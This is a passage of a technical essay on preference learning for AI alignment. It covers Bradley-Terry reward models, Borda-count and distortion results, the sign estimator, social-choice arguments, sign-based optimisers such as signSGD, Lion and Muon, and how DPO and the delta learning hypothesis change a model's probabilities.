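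Aouad and his co-authors proved a version of this for people who judge responses by a weighted sum of features. If the differences in features follow a normal distribution, the Bradley-Terry fit points in the same direction as a weighted average of everyone's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of that person's choices, so people who choose almost at random get the most weight. The weight shrinks only in inverse proportion to the strength of a person's preferences, so the influence of people with extremely strong preferences levels off. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that these people are ignored.

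With more than two responses, the fitted scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model with a free score for each response ranks responses by their Borda counts, provided that all pairs are equally common in the data. At the best fit, every response $a$ satisfies

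$$\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big) = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

where $\hat r$ is the fitted score and $P$ is the share of people's choices that favour $a$ over $b$. The left side grows with the score of $a$ and the right side is proportional to its Borda count, so a higher count means a higher score.

The Borda count can favour a response that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, three equally common types of people judge summaries:

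| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks it first.

The ranking also depends on which responses the developers compare. In another of the paper's examples, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited labels. To see how often this could happen, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top answer on 136. The data are survey answers rather than chatbot responses, and the utilities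 depend on an assumed formula, but the problem doesn't seem limited to contrived populations.

Disagreement can also come from the labelling instructions. In one well-known dataset, some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, one trained only on the helpfulness labels 52%, and one trained on both 25%. They also trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response, and ranked responses by the bottom of that range. This cut the rate to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by only two percentage points.

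### The sign estimator

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model can rank two responses wrongly even if, in every pair, most people prefer the response with the higher average utility. The model goes wrong in such cases because it fits the sizes of the majority preferences as well as their signs, which are all correct.

Aouad and his co-authors therefore fit only the signs. Their sign estimator replaces the Bradley-Terry loss (cross-entropy) with the 0-1 loss, which counts the labels that the scores contradict. Its one assumption is that people's preferences are symmetric around the average. For any pair of responses, as many people must value the difference at a given amount above the average as at the same amount below it.

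Let $t$ be the average difference in utility between two responses and $\epsilon$ a person's deviation from that average. The first response then wins with probability

$$g(t) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\sigma(t+\epsilon)\big]$$

If $t = 0$, each person with deviation $\epsilon$ has a counterpart with deviation $-\epsilon$. Since $\sigma(\epsilon)+\sigma(-\epsilon)=1$, each pair averages $\tfrac12$, so $g(0)=\tfrac12$. Because $g$ is increasing, the majority prefers the first response exactly when its average utility is higher. The scores that contradict the fewest labels are therefore those that rank responses by average utility.

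For example, suppose half of people give accuracy a weight of 2 and humour a weight of −1, while the other half give accuracy no weight and humour a weight of 1. The average weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for humour. With normally distributed features, a Bradley-Terry model gives humour about 23% as much weight as accuracy, because it discounts the first group's stronger preferences. The sign estimator correctly gives humour no weight.

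When utility is a weighted sum of features, the estimator finds the direction of the average weights but not their overall size. The direction determines the relative sizes of all differences in average utility between responses, so the missing scale only changes which $\beta$ developers should use in KL-regularised training. Pooling signs across many pairs can therefore recover much of the information about magnitude that each label omits.

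This requires more data. The angle between the estimated and true directions shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of labels. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many labels, rather than the four times needed at the more usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$. Minimising the 0-1 loss exactly is also computationally intractable in general, so Aouad et al. use a smooth approximation, essentially the sigmoid loss that other researchers have used against random flips.

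The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to another across 43,834 pairs. Compared with the Bradley-Terry fit, the sign estimator reduced the angular error from 63 to 41 degrees, and the share of pairs where the model's ranking differed from that of average utility from about 12% to 8%. The researchers did not make the simulated preferences symmetric, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But the simulated people are a language model's guesses about real ones. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports better predictions on real human-feedback datasets, although predicting people's choices does not test whether the method recovers their average utility.

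The sign estimator fails on the opening example. The 70% are each 1.2 above the average and the 30% are each 2.8 below it, so the distribution is far from symmetric. The option wins 52.6% of comparisons, so the 0-1 loss favours it, just as the Bradley-Terry loss does. Symmetry is a poor assumption when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students to say less about a grant for low-income ones.

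### What anonymous labels can't show

No other loss function would solve this. Suppose everyone in a second population values the option at +0.10. It wins 52.6% of comparisons there too, so anonymous labels from the two populations look identical, even though the average value is negative in the first and positive in the second. Shirali and colleagues proved more generally that, with at least two types of people and two responses, no method can reliably learn how responses rank by average utility without information about who gave which label.

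Even two labels from the same person help distinguish the two populations. If people judged the pair twice, independently, they would repeat their first choice about 70% of the time in the opening example but only 50% in the second population. Shirali and his co-authors use paired labels like these to estimate how much people's preferences vary, and correct DPO accordingly. The correction is approximate because it ignores whether the strong preferences are mostly on one side.

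With a label from every type of person on every pair, exact learning is possible. Suppose that a panel of ten has seven people who value the option at +1 and three who value it at −3. The probability that all ten pick the option, divided by the probability that all ten reject it, is

$$e^{7\times 1 + 3\times(-3)} = e^{-2}$$

Unanimous rejections are therefore 7.4 times as common as unanimous approvals, and dividing the exponent by ten gives the true average of −0.2. But only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous, so nearly all the data would be discarded. Shirali and colleagues proved that a broad class of methods that train the policy directly, as DPO does, have the same problem. With more than three types, any such method that learns the best policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids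 this, but requires more resources.

Response times could replace information about who gave each label. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same psychological model of decisions as the earlier work on response times, but lets preferences differ from person to person. It proves that anonymous choices and response times together reveal the average utility, even if each person judges only one pair. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so a naturally cautious labeller would look like someone with weak preferences.

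### How much average utility is lost

If developers can't learn the average exactly, they might still get close to it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the shortfall with a ratio called distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{highest average utility of any allowed policy}}{\text{average utility of the learned policy}}$$

They consider the worst case over all populations, assuming unlimited labels. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers a response worth $u$ to one worth $v$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u-v))$. The Bradley-Terry temperature parameter $\kappa$ is the same for everyone, and a higher $\kappa$ means people choose more consistently.

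If each person gives only one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

This is 1.08 at $\kappa = 1$, 2.07 at $\kappa = 4$ and 5.0 at $\kappa = 10$, and about $\kappa/2$ for large $\kappa$. To see where the loss comes from, suppose that $\kappa = 10$ and that 4.8% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 95.2% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly, so the labels can't be used to tell A from the other responses. But A has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other response, and a method that has to guess among many responses will almost always miss it.

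Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no allowed rival beats more than half the time, matches this limit. It treats training as a game between two policies that both have to stay close to the reference policy. One of the allowed rivals is the policy with the highest average utility, so the learned policy wins at least half of its comparisons against that one too. Gölz and colleagues combine this with a linear bound on the logistic function:

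$$\sigma\big(\kappa(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \kappa\Big(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\Big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\frac12}{\kappa}$$

Let $u$ be a person's utility for a response from the learned policy and $v$ the same person's utility for a response from the best policy. The left side is at least zero when averaged over people and responses, so the best policy's average utility is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the learned policy's. The factor $1/(4\ell)$ equals the limit above.

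Standard training, with a Bradley-Terry reward model or DPO, has weaker guarantees. The table shows how distortion grows when $\kappa$ is large.

| Method | Policy can move freely | Policy must stay near the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one label per person | About $\kappa/2$ | About $\kappa/2$ |
| Nash learning | About $\kappa/2$ | About $\kappa/2$ |
| Standard training | Between about $\kappa$ and a multiple of $\kappa^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ |

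The exponential case requires a response that is common in the comparisons but that the reference policy almost never gives. The reward model learns about all other responses mainly from how they compare with this one, so it can rank them badly against each other. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential distortion. If the compared responses come from the reference policy, standard training with a cap on the rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. The exponential result is therefore more a reason to avoid reusing comparisons of another model's responses than an objection to Bradley-Terry models in general.

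Nash learning also gets the sign wrong in the opening example. On a scale from 0 to 1 with $\kappa = 4$, the larger group could value the option at 0.25 and the alternative at 0, while the smaller group values them at 0 and 0.75. Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives the option, because it wins 52.6% of comparisons. The average utility is 0.175 instead of the alternative's 0.225, a distortion of 1.29, which is within the guarantee of 2.07.

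A chatbot that knows something about its users can give different people different responses. In the opening example, giving the option only to the 70% who want it would raise the average value from −0.2 to 0.7. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. The method still needs only one label per person. The number of labels it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is higher when the groups are small. When the members of a group share a favourite response and the policy is allowed to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

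Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which trains one policy for everyone. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning was worse for the worst-off group than no training. But the method requires developers to know which groups a user belongs to, and the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings. Personalisation also can't settle questions that need the same answer for everyone.

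### Majority or average

John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for average utility in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility, society's preferences do too, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. If society also treats people symmetrically, it must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Aouad and his co-authors rely on this argument but note that Harsanyi's utilities describe choices between gambles, while theirs describe choices between certain outcomes.

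Shirali and colleagues add the practical argument that choices depend only on differences in utility, so labels can't show whether all of one person's utilities should be higher by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't change which response has the highest average utility, but it could change who is worst off. A rule that maximises the worst-off person's utility would therefore depend on information the labels don't contain.

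Other targets give the minority some protection without letting it decide everything. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for a policy that reflects each group in proportion to its size. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, minimise the largest regret of any group, meaning how far it falls short of its own best outcome. In the opening example, these targets lead to very different policies if there is no KL penalty:

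| Target | How often the policy gives the option | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | −0.20 |
| Proportional | 70% | −0.14 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 25% | −0.05 |
| Average utility | 0% | 0 |

The average is not always the fairest or safest choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their preferences if doing so gave them more influence. Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive, such as following the preference of one person chosen at random. In the example, that rule would also give the option 70% of the time.

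The hardest objection is that averaging requires a common scale for different people's utilities. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more options can satisfy a short list of basic fairness conditions. Echenique and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes utilities only rank each person's options and can't be compared between people. Averaging therefore avoids the theorem only if there is a way to compare utilities between people. Willingness to pay is one way, but it favours the rich, since a dollar usually matters less to them.

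Comparison labels can't supply it, even if they show who gave each one. Someone who picks the option 5% of the time may value it at −3 and choose as consistently as everyone else. Or they may value it at −1 and choose three times as consistently, and the labels would look the same. If the whole 30% were like this, the average in the opening example would be +0.4 instead of −0.2, and the majority would have been right. Developers could instead rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, so that each person counts equally. With only two options, each person would then value one at 1 and the other at 0, and the option with the higher average would be the one most people prefer.

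## Optimisers that use only the sign of the gradient

The third premise is that updates with correct signs move a model towards the best policy. Its clearest support comes from optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's parameters during training. Some discard the size of every gradient and still work well.

For each parameter, gradient descent calculates the gradient, which is how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased. It then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the gradient's size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is used to train large models, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

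*signSGD* (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, 2018) analysed a method that keeps only the sign of each parameter's estimated gradient. If the sign is positive, the parameter goes down by a fixed step $\delta$, and if it is negative, the parameter goes up by $\delta$.

### What a wrong sign costs

Bernstein and his co-authors proved a limit on how much the loss changes, on average, in one step:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{change in loss}] \;\le\; -\delta\sum_i |g_i| \;+\; 2\delta\sum_i |g_i|\,P_i \;+\; \frac{\delta^2}{2}\sum_i L_i$$

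Here $g_i$ is the true gradient of parameter $i$, $P_i$ is the probability that its estimate has the wrong sign, and $L_i$ limits how sharply the loss curves. The first sum is the improvement if every sign is right. The second is the reduction in that improvement due to wrong signs. A wrong sign raises the loss by $\delta|g_i|$ instead of lowering it by the same amount, a difference of $2\delta|g_i|$. The last sum accounts for overshooting and is negligible when the steps are small.

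The harm from a wrong sign is therefore proportional to the size of the true gradient. Suppose two parameters have gradients of 10 and 0.1, and the step is 0.01. With both signs right, the loss falls by about 0.101. If only the small gradient has the wrong sign, the loss falls by about 0.099, but if only the large one does, the loss rises by about 0.099.

Wrong signs are also most likely where they do the least harm. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the noise in an estimate, then the probability of a wrong sign, $P_i$, is at most $\sigma_i/|g_i|$. Multiplying this by the harm a wrong sign does, $2\delta|g_i|$, cancels the gradient, so the expected harm from a parameter is at most $2\delta\sigma_i$, however large its gradient. Larger batches reduce $\sigma_i$. With batches that grow with the length of training, signSGD approaches a point where the gradient is zero about as fast as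 SGD does, though neither method guarantees the lowest possible loss.

### Majority votes among workers

Developers often split training across many computers, called workers. In the voting version of signSGD, each worker estimates the gradient from its own data and sends only the signs to a central server, which returns the majority sign for each parameter. As with judges, adding workers helps only if each one gets the sign right more than half the time.

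Bernstein and colleagues secured this condition by assuming that the noise is symmetric and has a single peak. If $S_i = |g_i|/\sigma_i$ is the ratio of signal to noise, then

$$P_i \le \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{9S_i^2} & \text{if } S_i > 2/\sqrt3 \\[2mm] \dfrac12 - \dfrac{S_i}{2\sqrt3} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the gradient noise is symmetric with one peak, at most 6% of signs are wrong when the gradient is twice the noise, 21% when they are equal and 47% when the gradient is a tenth of the noise. Under this assumption, a vote among $M$ workers reduces the noise term in the guarantee by a factor of $\sqrt M$, as much as averaging their full gradients does. The assumption is reasonable for large batches, because averages of many examples tend towards a normal distribution. The noise measured in image classifiers also looked roughly symmetric, with one peak.

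Noise also restores some of the information about magnitude that the signs leave out. When a gradient is small compared with its noise, its sign is right only slightly more often than wrong, so the parameter's steps mostly cancel. If the noise is normal, the parameter's average movement is then roughly proportional to $S_i$. *signSGD with Majority Vote Is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) found that every gradient in one image classifier had fallen into this low-signal range after about 40 passes through the data. Choice rates reveal the size of a preference in a similar way.

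The same paper reports that voting cut the time to train a larger image classifier by 25%, with slightly lower accuracy on new images. Voting also limits the damage from faulty workers. In ordinary SGD, one worker can ruin the model by sending an infinite gradient. With voting, training still converges if fewer than half the workers reverse or randomise their estimates, provided they choose how to alter the estimates before seeing them.

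Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, considered faulty workers who know the true gradient and coordinate their votes. The worst they can do is all vote against the true sign of every parameter. If honest workers are right with probability $p$ and a share $\alpha$ of workers are faulty, correct votes make up $(1-\alpha)p$ of the total on average. This has to exceed one half, so training tolerates

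$$\alpha < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

The limit is 44% of workers at $p = 0.9$, 33% at $p = 0.75$ and 9% at $p = 0.55$. As training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, $p$ falls towards one half unless the batches grow. Even a small group could then stop the model from settling, although wrong signs do little harm at that stage.

### When the usual sign is wrong

When the noise isn't symmetric, voting can move a parameter in the wrong direction. Suppose a gradient estimate is −1 three quarters of the time and +7 one quarter of the time. Its mean is +1, so the parameter should go down. But the estimate is usually negative, so signSGD usually moves the parameter up, and the average movement is half a step up per update.

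The vote becomes less accurate with more workers. It is wrong 75% of the time with one worker, 90% with five and 98% with 15. If the server instead averaged the 15 full estimates and then took the sign, it would be wrong 8% of the time. The vote fails because it ignores the size of each estimate, just as a 70% majority with weak preferences can outvote a 30% minority with strong ones.

Signs can also fail when there is no noise and every sign is correct. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, showed this with a family of losses that includes

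$$f(x_1,x_2) = 0.4\,|x_1+x_2| + |x_1-x_2|$$

The loss is lowest when both parameters are zero. Suppose both start positive. The gradient is (1.4, −0.6) when $x_1$ is larger and (−0.6, 1.4) when $x_2$ is larger. Ordinary gradient descent alternates between these two gradients, and each pair of steps lowers both parameters. SignSGD always moves one parameter down and the other up by the same amount, so their sum never changes and they can never both be zero, whatever the step size.

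Bernstein's bound doesn't cover this loss, because the loss isn't smooth where $x_1 = x_2$. However, Karimireddy and his co-authors found the same failure on a smooth loss when each gradient came from a single data point. So besides correct signs, the third premise needs either the components that shrink when only signs are kept to matter less than those that grow, or some way to recover the lost information.

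### Remembering what the sign leaves out

Karimireddy and colleagues' repair, error feedback, stores the part of each gradient that the signs omit and adds it to the next one. If $e$ is the stored remainder, $\gamma$ the learning rate and $d$ the number of parameters, each step is

$$p = \gamma g + e, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\sum_i|p_i|}{d}\,\mathrm{sign}(p), \qquad x \leftarrow x-\Delta, \qquad e \leftarrow p-\Delta$$

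The update $\Delta$ still moves every parameter by the same amount, which is now the average size of the entries in $p$. The table shows the method applied to the loss above, starting with $x_1$ larger than $x_2$ by one learning rate. All values in the table except the gradients are in units of the learning rate.

| Step | Gradient | Gradient plus remainder | Amount subtracted | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
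| 1 | (1.4, −0.6) | (1.4, −0.6) | (1, −1) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| 2 | (−0.6, 1.4) | (−0.2, 1.8) | (−1, 1) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| 3 | (1.4, −0.6) | (2.2, 0.2) | (1.2, 1.2) | (1, −1) |

After two steps, the remainder is large enough to change a sign, and both parameters finally go down.

The method works because $x - e$ changes by exactly $-\gamma g$ at each step, as the parameters would under SGD. The remainder $e$ stays bounded, so the parameters $x$ stay close to $x - e$. For smooth losses, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the method eventually converges as fast as SGD.

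They also tested error feedback on an image classifier. With batches of 128 images, SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients) reached 75.4% accuracy. Signs scaled by the average gradient size scored 2.2 points lower, and error feedback scored 0.9 points lower. With batches of eight, the scaled signs scored 36 points lower than SGD, but error feedback was within 0.6 points of it.

Error feedback did not always improve results in the voting experiments in *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020), possibly because it carried wrong majority decisions into later steps.

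### Adam, Lion and Muon

Adam, like several other popular optimisers, is closely related to signSGD. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Without the averaging, this is $g/|g|$, which is the sign. With long averages, Adam moves the parameter in the correct direction in the skewed example, at 28% of the full step, because the average gradient is 1 and the root of the average square is 3.6. With short averages it can fail, and Bernstein and colleagues point out that known examples of Adam failing to converge also use noise with two peaks.

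Lion takes the sign of a running average, using two different averaging rates. Muon works on whole matrices of parameters. It keeps the directions in which an update would change a matrix but makes them all equally strong, which is the matrix version of taking a sign. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that both have consistently trained language models faster than AdamW, the standard version of Adam.

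Their explanation is that gradients in language models have heavy-tailed noise, meaning extreme values are common enough for the variance to be infinite. An extreme value can make SGD move a parameter far in the wrong direction, but signSGD moves it by the same amount however large the gradient is. Yu and colleagues proved that signSGD, Lion and Muon all converge under such noise. If the variance is finite, the average gradient shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ steps. If only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, the rate is $T^{-1/5}$. The explanation fits the smaller advantage that Lion and Muon have on images, where extreme gradients are rarer.

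Kornilov, Zmushko and colleagues (2025), in *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, proved related guarantees that hold with high probability in a single run. When they trained a language model with 130 million parameters, SignSGD with momentum reached a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) of 18.4, compared with 18.7 for AdamW and 19.0 for SGD with a cap on the size of each gradient. The difference from AdamW is small, but it is striking that such a simple method can compete with it.

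### Signs of gradients and signs of labels

This is strong evidence that training can discard the size of each update, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same with the size of each preference.

An optimiser recomputes the gradient of the same objective at every step, so if a step overshoots, the next gradient has the opposite sign and the parameter moves back. Errors in labels may not be corrected this way. Suppose one parameter of a reward model sets how much it rewards a confident tone, and the right value is 0. If judges share a liking for confidence, the loss on their labels might be lowest at 0.5. SignSGD would then move the parameter to 0.5 and keep it there, and each step with the correct sign for that loss would take it further from 0.

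The guarantees for signSGD assume that gradient estimates are right on average, so they don't cover a shared bias of this kind. They also depend on wrong signs being rare where the gradient is large, but judges can be wrong most often about serious faults, such as a medical error that is hard to spot.

Labels also discard magnitude earlier than signSGD does. SignSGD adds up the gradients from a batch before taking the sign, so one example with a large gradient can outweigh several with small ones. A comparison label keeps only the sign of a single difference, before anything is added up, so better spelling on two prompts could count for more than the removal of a dangerous medical error on a third. In this respect, labels are more like the votes of separate workers, which fail on skewed gradients, than the updates of Lion or Muon.

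Error feedback stores what the signs of the gradient omit, so it needs the full gradient. Comparison labels omit strength of preference, so developers can't make a similar correction unless they collect that information separately.

### Optimising a policy directly from comparisons

Some methods collect new comparisons at every step and use them to update the policy without a reward model, which makes the analogy closer. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, add a small random change $\mu v$ to the policy's parameters $\theta$, where $v$ is a random direction and $\mu$ is a small number. Judges compare the behaviour of the changed policy with that of the original. If the changed policy wins the majority of comparisons, the parameters move along $v$, and otherwise they move along $-v$. This works because, for small changes,

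$$V(\theta+\mu v) - V(\theta) \approx \mu\,\nabla V(\theta)\cdot v$$

where $V$ is the policy's average true reward and $\nabla V$ is its gradient. If the vote is right, the step goes uphill whichever policy wins. Averaged over random directions, the steps point exactly along the gradient.

Zhang and Ying's earlier method, from *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), also estimates the size of the difference, so it has to assume a formula for how judges choose. They compared the two methods on a simulated running robot with simulated judges. When the judges followed the assumed Bradley-Terry formula, the sign method did slightly worse, earning an average reward of 1,589 against the earlier method's 1,734. When the judges followed a linear formula instead, the sign method did better, earning 1,542 against 1,346. A standard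 pipeline with a reward model did far worse than either method in both cases, because its policy learned to raise the modelled reward while its true reward fell.

These policies had only about 6,000 parameters, and the bound on their error grows with the square root of that number. Kornilov and colleagues used a similar method to fine-tune a language model with 350 million parameters. The model reached 63.8% accuracy on a language-inference task, against 58.7% for a version that also used the size of each difference in loss. However, the comparisons came from a calculated loss rather than from judges. Comparisons also contain less information than gradients. In Kornilov's guarantees for symmetric noise, halving the target size of the remaining gradient requires about 16 times as many gradient estimates, but 64 times as many comparisons.

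Zhang and Ying describe a counterpart to the skewed example. One policy always earns a reward of 1. The alternative usually takes a gamble that has a 20% chance of earning 5 and earns nothing if it fails. If the alternative gambles three quarters of the time and takes a certain reward of 2 the rest of the time, it earns 1.25 on average but wins only 40% of comparisons between single outcomes, even if the judges never make a mistake. A majority vote would therefore choose the worse policy, and more votes would make this more certain.

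The remedy is again to average before taking the sign. If judges compare batches of $D$ outcomes from each policy, the largest difference in value they might get wrong shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt D$. But judges have to weigh all the outcomes in a batch together, which becomes harder as $D$ grows.

New comparisons don't remove a bias the judges share, either. Zhang and Ying assume that a batch's chance of winning always rises with its true average reward. If judges reward a confident tone for its own sake, this assumption fails, and each new round can push the policy in the same wrong direction.

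## How a correct comparison changes the model

Suppose that judges share no bias and every label is right. Training can still make the model worse, depending on how an update changes its probabilities. DPO minimises this loss on each pair:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A training step on one pair moves the model's parameters in the direction

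$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The terms in the brackets raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. The factor before the brackets makes the step largest for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

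The loss depends only on how likely the chosen response is relative to the rejected one, so it doesn't determine either probability. If the reference policy gives each response 20% of the time, a policy that gives the chosen response 40% of the time and the rejected one 10% has the same loss as a policy that gives them 4% and 1% of the time. The second policy puts the other 95% of its probability on responses outside the comparison.

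Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the two gradients in the brackets. A small step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\begin{aligned}\text{gap between chosen and rejected:}&\quad \|g_w-g_l\|^2\\ \text{chosen response:}&\quad \|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\end{aligned}$$

The gap can't shrink, because a squared length is never negative. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. In that case, the part of the update that makes the rejected response less likely lowers the chosen response's probability by more than the other part raises it.

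### Learning from two weak responses

If only the difference between two responses matters, neither may need to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak response to an even weaker one, even when imitating the better one would make the model worse.

They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. The model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, normally wrote 5.9 per response.

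| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 (DPO) | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 (DPO) | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another (DPO) | 6.1 |

This is evidence that a model can learn something neither response demonstrates from the direction of the difference between them. But the model turned nearly every word into a heading, because the labels left out magnitude and so didn't indicate how many headings were enough.

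The next experiment compared responses on general quality. Geng and his co-authors trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller model, so the training data contained no response better than it could already write. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the score to 63.2, and training it to imitate its own responses lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but the drop with reversed labels makes it more convincing.

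A full-scale run gave a much larger gain. The researchers started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model not yet trained on preferences, and used about 271,000 prompts. For each prompt, they labelled a response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as better than one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, without checking either. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, for which GPT-4o had judged responses from much stronger models, gave an average of 63.0.

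The larger Qwen model averaged 57.5, about the same as the model in training, but it was far better at mathematics (63.1 against 31.2 on the MATH benchmark). Some of the gain may have come from that strength in mathematics. Pairs from two Llama models provide a cleaner test, because the better of the two scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the model in training started at 76.0%. Training on these pairs raised that model's accuracy to 81.5%.

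The labels didn't have to be perfect either. GPT-4o's labels for the same responses matched 80.5% of the labels based on model size, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average of 62.9.

### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, which classifies examples by a weighted sum of their features. The student, its two teachers and the correct answer are directions in $d$-dimensional space. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one, $\theta^*$.

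If the student learns to prefer the better teacher's answers to the worse teacher's, its average update is proportional to $\theta_c-\theta_r$, where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the teachers' directions, scaled to length one. The part of this update that points towards the correct answer is

$$(\theta_c-\theta_r)\cdot\theta^* = \alpha_c-\alpha_r$$

where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the teachers' angles to $\theta^*$. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, even if both teachers are worse than the student.

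The rest of the update consists of the teachers' errors, which harm the student if they align with errors it already makes. In a space with many dimensions, random errors rarely align. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs improve the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000. Training also has to stop before the student starts to fit the teachers' errors.

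The proof helps explain why weak pairs can work, but real teachers' errors are not random. Language models learn from similar text, so a teacher may share many of the student's mistakes.

To find the practical limits, Geng and his co-authors also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses on a five-point scale. Performance improved as the average gap in quality grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The gain was smaller when the chosen responses came from a model much weaker than the one being trained.

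Training harmed the model when the 72-billion-parameter model's responses were chosen over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. In both pairings, the chosen and rejected responses became less probable during training. Geng et al. suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than those of the model being trained, because it then learns to avoid good behaviour.

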